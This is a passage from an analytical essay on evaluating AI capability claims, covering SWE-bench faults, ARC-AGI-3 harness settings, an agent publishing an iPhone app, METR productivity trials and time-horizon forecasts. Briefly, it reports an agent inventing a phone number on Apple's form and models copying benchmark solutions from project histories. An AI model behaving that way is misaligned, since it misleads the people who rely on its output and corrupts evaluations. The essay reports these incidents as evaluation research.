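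By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This could have reflected the models' limits or faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

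In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

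The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. The best models were already close to that ceiling, so the slowdown was weak evidence of their limits.

OpenAI also found an error that raised scores. The problems and their official fixes come from public projects, so they can end up in models' training data. Every model that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of them from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to reproduce details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one,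 its written reasoning recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description didn't. Nobody could tell from a score how much faulty tests had lowered it and how much memorization had raised it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The Decoder reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

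If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed what the description left out, or seen the answers. Each of these raises the score without showing that the model is a better programmer.

### Why failing shows less than passing

One clean success is enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every other reason for a failure, such as a faulty test, unsuitable settings or too small a budget.

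OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how test software lowered a model's score. In ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had beaten a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters.

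OpenAI then switched to the settings it uses in its own products. It let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's record when it gets too long. The score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has since decided to report results under both kinds of conditions.

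The test conditions matter for the newer model GPT-6 Astra, for which ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, 3 September 2026. Under the standard conditions, every company's model gets the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Under the other conditions, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the model uses the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons.

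| Reasoning effort | Standard conditions | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better under the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than under standard conditions at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

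Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. The score under standard conditions is better for comparing models, while the adapter score shows what Astra can do as customers get it. People confused the two almost immediately. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the adapter score of 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this figure spread widely next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard conditions. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Under standard conditions, the increase from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

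Neither score shows that Astra is as generally capable as a person. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels, which ARC Prize calls a material milestone. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

### One agent, one app

Most benchmarks include only tasks that can be specified precisely and scored automatically, which excludes much of ordinary work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan and Toner, argue that this makes scores misleading in both directions. Developers can train a model on anything they can specify that precisely, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Scores may also understate ability, because testers who run hundreds of tasks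 can't spend much on each, or step in when a website requires the system to prove that it is human. The researchers also apply this criticism to METR's time horizon, which people often cite as evidence of rapid progress.

They recommend adding what they call open-world evaluations. In these, researchers give an AI agent, a system that can run commands and use websites by itself, one long and messy task, usually in a real setting. The researchers help the agent past obstacles irrelevant to the ability they want to test, then study the record of everything it did. In an earlier example, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The experiment cost about $20,000.

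For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to make a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they were mostly interested in the bureaucracy, which includes certificates, questionnaires, a privacy policy and a review by Apple. They did two dry runs first, and told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help.

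In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but four of those were because of Apple's rules or a crash in the software that ran the agent. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details the researchers had given it.

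The agent also invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, a mistake the researchers discovered only when they reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their warning about requests for help may have encouraged the agent to make up the number. The finished app works, although its sound switch does nothing and the screenshot on its store page has formatting errors. Apple approved it despite these flaws, so approval is weak evidence of quality.

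The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setup took another eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would need to do it only once. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

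A single success shows that an agent can publish an app under favourable conditions. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds once in ten could both have produced this result. It also can't be used to rank agents, and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly because the internet keeps changing. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the researchers never saw how the agent would have dealt with a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their count of avoidable interventions depends on a judgement that the crash was not the agent's fault.

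A failure in such a small trial is harder to interpret. The same project's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. This result is a useful warning against equating engineering with research. But the study covers only two questions, and laboratories have released stronger models since it appeared in July 2026.

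Another difficulty is that showing what agents can do doesn't establish whether anyone would want to use the result. Enthusiasts for Carlini's compiler saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce. The same problem arises with smaller pieces of code. According to Kapoor and colleagues, software maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. To find out how much AI matters now, researchers have to look at what happens when people use it for their own work.

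### Do programmers work faster with AI?

The best-known attempt to answer this is a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

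Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or the number of changes that developers submitted. AI can increase both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code, and developers may divide one job into several. In METR's trial, the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not affect what counted as a task. The researchers then estimated the change in working time, with an adjustment for how difficult each task was:

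change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Experts in economics predicted that AI would reduce the time developers took by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The developers themselves predicted a 24% reduction, and after the study they believed it had been 20%. The study measured a 19% increase. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers thought it had taken 48.

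Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, in which people who knew their projects very well had to meet high standards. The researchers warn that the result doesn't imply that AI is useless elsewhere, or that later models won't speed up the same developers. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect in a trial at Google. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, they gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results could both be right, because engineers with a set task have less knowledge of their own to rely on than people who have maintained a project for years.

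Developers in METR's trial estimated that AI had sped them up, but the trial measured a slowdown. This gap between belief and measurement may be a more lasting result than the slowdown itself. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust message than "AI slows down developers". The gap matters for every survey that asks workers or managers how much time AI saves them.

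METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports a change in completion time of −18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the new ones, with an interval from −15% to +9%. The direction had reversed from the first trial, but both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no speed-up.

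METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. The average therefore leaves out tasks that benefit most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

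Time measurements had also become less reliable. Developers now often work on something else while an agent runs, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

The refusals show that developers value AI, but they are weak evidence that it makes developers much faster, because participants in the first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks like those in Google's trial. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding back the work where AI helps most, but would lose the realism that made METR's first trial valuable.

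### More code, and how much more software?

Even a large time saving might change little if the extra work never reaches anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

AI's apparent effect on what programmers produce ranges from a near tripling, if only activity is measured, to perhaps almost nothing, if only downloads are. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of software work would predict this decline from one measure to the next, since people still have to decide what to build and make it usable for others. Inflated activity, which Becker and colleagues warn about, may also explain part of the decline. But releases and downloads are imperfect measures of value too. A release that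 fixes a security fault counts the same as one that changes a colour, and a program that a charity builds for its own staff may never appear in public download figures. People also have limited time to try new software, so downloads might stay flat even if the software improved.

Adoption figures cover the whole economy, but in less depth. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census Bureau survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. Roughly four in five firms still did not report using it, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI has already transformed most businesses.

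The share of firms that use AI is a much better measure of how widespread AI is than of how important it is to the firms that use it. It counts a bakery and a bank equally, although the bank may employ thousands of times as many people. It also treats a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its software department around agents. The share could therefore rise quickly with very little change from AI, or stay flat while a few large companies changed completely.

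### Small effects now, larger effects later

People who expect AI to become far more important reply that low impact today is weak evidence of low impact later. Part of their case is that studies and adoption take time. METR's first trial tested models from early 2025, and by the time the group had results for newer tools, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Firms take even longer to reorganise, and these delays matter more the faster AI improves.

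The reply also has a logical basis, because an observation supports one view over another only if the two views lead people to expect different things. Suppose someone who thinks AI will always have modest effects gives a 95% chance to modest effects in 2026, and someone who expects a transformation in the 2030s gives an 80% chance. An onlooker who thought the two views equally likely and then saw modest effects should raise the probability of the first view only to about 54%. These numbers are invented, but the real camps are in a similar position, since the *AI 2027* forecasters, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expected AI to behave much like earlier technologies for now.

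Current figures count more against people whose earlier predictions they contradict. Anyone who predicted that AI would double the output of finished software by 2026 has to explain why releases rose by only 30% in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study. The evidence would also become stronger if models kept improving for several more years, firms had time to adapt, and releases and downloads still barely increased. It would then be harder to attribute the small gains to delay, which would support the view that the main obstacles lie outside the models.

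Low impact is the weakest evidence when a danger depends on what a few people could do with a capable system. Before Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, the number of apps that agents had published by themselves may have been close to zero. Apple could have learned very little from that number about the spam it might soon receive, and it could learn considerably more from one agent that got an app through its review for $1,000.

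## How does a measured trend become a claim about the future?

Many claims that AI will soon take on far longer work are based on METR's chart of time horizons. One such claim, which Toner discussed, is the projection that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks by 2030. METR has tested AI systems only on tasks that take people up to about 30 hours, so predicting a date for month-long tasks requires a series of calculations and assumptions, which people can check or dispute one at a time.

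### Timing people and agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task that takes a person three seconds is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

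METR timed skilled people doing the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. One very slow attempt distorts the geometric mean (for two times, the square root of their product) less than it would an ordinary average. When METR had no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimated the length. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called it Time Horizon 1.1. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the lengths of 29% of these tasks are expert estimates.

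AI agents then attempt each of the same tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The agents are usually several times faster than people, but their speed isn't used in the calculation. A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, in hours of human work. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours.

### Reading off the horizon

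Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from almost certain success to almost certain failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task of length t. For each agent, METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

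horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in the note imply that its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. A user who can accept a 50% success rate could therefore try the model on tasks of about 12 hours, but one who needs 80% would need to stay close to an hour. The two horizons correspond to a curve with a β of about 0.6. Taken literally, that curve gives Opus 4.6 a 17% chance of completing a 167-hour task, although METR has never tested it on a task that long.

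METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's failures depend heavily on the kind of task.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. METR estimates both from one fitted curve, so an agent's results on very easy tasks can change the estimates for hard ones. In one test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. A model with those results would be better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

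What an 80% horizon refers to is also somewhat unclear. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. He estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty may therefore do much worse across all one-hour tasks. Moss's 80% horizon changes by roughly a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to tasks of average difficulty or to all tasks of a given length. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar analysis gave values about twice METR's, whereas Moss's figures for all tasks of a given length were far below METR's.

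### A line through the models

METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. It fits that line by ordinary regression:

log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A March 2026 correction later lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

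| Model | Release | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

These intervals are too wide for the chart to show much about small differences between models. Opus 4.5's interval on the newer suite runs from under three hours to over twelve. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the intervals of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

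Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If METR chose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, and the line would move up without becoming much steeper. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Later estimates depend on the starting year and the task suite.

| Models released from | Original suite, days per doubling | Version 1.1, days per doubling |
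|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 2019 figure for version 1.1 reuses the old values for the earliest models, which METR didn't test again. From 2023 onwards, measured growth is faster on the newer suite mainly because GPT-4's horizon fell by about a third and GPT-5's rose by about half, although the models were the same and METR had mostly changed the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that such figures are based on few tasks. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

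### From 16 hours to a working month

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, summarising a report by The Decoder, gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The usual target is 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn its way around a company as they do. The calculation takes two lines:

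doublings needed = log2(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

time needed = 3.4 × doubling time

The horizon would reach one month in about 10 months if it doubled every 89 days, or in about 22 months if it doubled every 196 days. The table repeats this calculation starting from each end of the interval, with time counted from May 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
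| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 13 months (May 2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months (March 2027) | 22 months (March 2028) |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5 months (September 2026) | 10 months (March 2027) |

The earliest of these dates has passed, and METR's chart can't show whether it was right, because the suite has no month-long tasks.

Over longer periods, the doubling time matters more than the starting point. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon on the original suite. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, it would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, that would add 0.6 years. If each doubling instead took twice as long, that would add 4.8 years.

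Extending a measured trend shows what would happen if the trend continued. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, extends METR's trend line to tasks that take a working month and a working year. It calls its dates an extrapolation, "not a forecast of product replacement". To turn the extrapolation into a forecast, someone also has to judge how likely its assumptions are to hold.

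| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| How long people take | Measured for most tasks, estimated for the rest |
| How often agents succeed | Measured |
| The 50% horizon | Calculated, assuming a logistic curve |
| The doubling time | Calculated, assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale |
| The trend continues | Assumed |
| The tasks represent real work | Assumed, with some partial tests |
| Longer tasks mean the same thing | Assumed |

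### Will the doubling continue?

So far, progress has been faster than the long-run trend predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, estimated that doubling at the 2019–2025 rate would give a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours by early May.

The pace since 2025 is harder to estimate. METR added o3 to its chart in April 2025, and on the newer suite o3's horizon is 121 minutes. The horizon doubled three times between o3 and Mythos Preview, reaching 16 hours in just under 13 months, or about one doubling every 130 days. That matches the trend since 2023 and is slower than the 89-day rate. But even if o3's value were exact, the interval around Mythos Preview's value would be consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from 81 to 186 days.

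Whether the trend continues depends on what has been driving it. Kwa and colleagues expected growth to speed up from training models to act as agents and from using AI to do AI research, but they expected limits on computing power to slow it down. The computing power used to train leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they doubted that it could grow by many more factors of ten in five years. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend since 2024, predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies can't keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful attempts, once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets.

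Past results alone don't determine the forecast. Moss fitted four curves to the results of models up to December 2025. In one, ability grows steadily, which corresponds to METR's constant doubling. In two others it accelerates, and in the last it levels off. All four fitted past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts, and on the curve that levels off, AI almost never reaches a month-long horizon. A METR researcher objected that some of the curves would fit the models from before 2023 badly. Moss added those models and reported that the fits still differed little. METR says that growth hasn't shown any sign of slowing, and that when a curve with a ceiling is fitted to the early, rising part alone, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

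Some forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the one before. One argument is that an AGI able to do everything human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. In a January 2026 note on METR's website, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how much growth will speed up. The timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a setting for this called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". According to the note, changing it alone can move the model's forecast for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

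A simplified calculation shows how a small setting can have such a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) days

or simply n × D if r is 1. The table starts from 16 hours with a first doubling of 131 days. Its more distant target is 125 years of human work, which Moss mentions as the AI Futures Project's level for an automated coder. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 14 doublings away.

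| Each doubling takes | Time to one working month | Time to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13 months | 2.8 years |
| The same time | 15 months | 5.0 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 16 months | 9.9 years |

The assumption makes little difference to the wait for the nearer target but more than triples it for the distant one. A few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to tell which row is right.

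### Do the tasks represent real work?

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores the result, so the tasks require little judgement about what a good result would be. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource. A single mistake rarely causes the agent to fail. The surroundings hardly change unless the agent changes them.

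METR scored the longer tasks in its suite on 16 kinds of "messiness" to test whether messiness affects agents' performance. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence for the slope of the trend within the suite, but weaker evidence about jobs far messier than anything METR tested. In later work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

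The people METR timed also knew less about each project than the project's regular staff. In one small experiment, METR gave outside contractors real repair jobs from its own software. One job took the engineer in charge of the code 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On the four jobs timed for both groups, the engineers were about 5 to 18 times as fast. The AI agents succeeded roughly as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the engineers' times would. METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

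Outside software, horizons can be far shorter. The January note reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. If visual computer use improved at the same rate as software, it would lag by 16 to 19 months if horizons doubled every 89 days, or by around three years if they doubled every 196 days. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which gives this calculation some support.

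For some work, a horizon may not mean much. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR's note says the reason is still unclear. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks and found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it. Where that link is weak, an employer can learn little from a doubling of the horizon about which tasks AI can take over.

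### Is a month of work just a longer task?

On a logarithmic chart of time horizons, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of 26 models, and compared it with the time humans take to do the task. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

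They see no reason in advance to expect the steady relationship between task length and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levelled off again somewhere between a day and a month, horizons would rise sharply with little real progress. If difficulty rose steeply, horizons would stall even while the models kept improving.

Long tasks might differ from short ones for practical reasons. METR defines a task as one coherent piece of work that nobody could easily divide among several people, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration, according to the January note. The note also raises the question of whether a three-year horizon would mean that AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.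 METR's data can't be used to settle this, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

Even METR's longest tasks are poorly measured. Version 1.1 of the task suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people have been timed on only five. METR compared estimates with real times where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from HCAST, the largest part of the suite, in which METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

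Errors in METR's estimates of task length probably don't cancel out. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. One correction for this would lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

METR has acknowledged for some time that its task suite is becoming too easy for leading models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans to extend the method, since leading models could already do many of the tasks. The newer suite doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. Since May, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, in which only five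 of the 228 tasks are that long. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, describe the chart as ending with Mythos Preview and say that extending the method to longer tasks seems difficult. METR is also studying how benchmark success translates into real-world effects.

The month-long target therefore lies about ten times beyond the point where METR trusts its own measurements.

### Witkin's case against the chart

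In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks people should discard the chart. He considers its tasks contrived and points out that in the original paper no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of them. But his main objections concern the data.

Contamination may have inflated the measured horizons, because about a third of all HCAST tasks have published solutions, which models may have memorised in training. Witkin could trace 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's original suite, and found that in 21 of them the tasks or their solutions were public. METR counts only about 15% of the newer suite as public, and later recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced this drop almost entirely to a few machine-learning research tasks, and Anthropic said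 it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. For most models, memorised public tasks can't explain the horizon unless METR has misjudged which tasks are public.

Witkin also objects that METR's human times are too long and come from too few people. Each HCAST task had about three successful attempts, mostly by people from METR's professional network. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work earned more, although it also gave bonuses for speed. In METR's recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR itself says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

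The usual defence of the trend is that if the estimated human task times are all too long by the same factor, the line shifts but its slope stays the same. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with task length, because nobody can do a ten-second task much faster than ten seconds, while a specialist might finish an "eight-hour" task in one hour. If so, the true doubling time would be longer than the measured one. He adds that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty about human times, which METR's March note confirms.

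By a rough calculation, if METR's shortest task times are right but its longest are ten times too long, the wait for a time horizon of one working month grows from 22 months to nearly five years. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. With that error, the real range would be only 10 doublings, so the doubling time would rise from 196 days to about 261. Mythos Preview's horizon would also fall from 16 hours to 1.6, leaving 6.7 doublings to a working month.

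The tenfold error is hypothetical, and the bias could also go the other way. METR counts only successful attempts, and people often failed on the longer tasks, so the true lengths may be greater than the recorded ones. Kwa and colleagues think they may even have underestimated the pace of progress for this reason. Random errors in the human times hardly changed their results, but that doesn't answer Witkin's argument that the errors are not random. According to the January note, even errors that grow with length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the range of lengths is so wide, but they could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. The 89-day figure comes from that acceleration, and so do the earliest dates.

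Newer models complete many tasks that older ones could not, and Witkin's objections, which concern how long the tasks really are, don't change that. His conclusion that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart therefore goes too far. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the clear trend line as a sign that METR is measuring something real. The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian is better evidence. They dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the models' abilities directly from the models' results. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the steady rise does not come from that assumption, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

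The January note estimated a long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, which puts a month-long horizon in 2030. Its author still stands by both. The slope describes past progress on self-contained software and research tasks, and it has survived most of the checks that METR and others have made. The date is much less secure because it depends on the doubling continuing and on month-long tasks resembling the ones METR has tested. We can infer little from it about an engineer's job unless those tasks also resemble real work.

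## How can claims about systems that do not exist yet be judged?

METR's 2030 date for month-long software tasks is a forecast that can be checked in four years. Until then, people can judge it by how well similar forecasts have turned out and how good the reasons behind it are. How much each test helps depends on the claim. Predictions of next year's benchmark scores can be compared with a record of earlier predictions, but the claim that advanced AI could wipe out humanity rests almost entirely on argument.

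### Writing a forecast that can fail

People can score a forecast only if it has a date, a probability, a question with a clear answer, and a record that the forecaster can't quietly change later. The claim "AI will transform medicine" has none of these.

Wording the question is often harder than choosing the probability, because a question precise enough to score may no longer be the one people cared about. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives an example from the forecasting website Metaculus. More than 1,300 people had together given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition so weak that the answer meant little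 for policy.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

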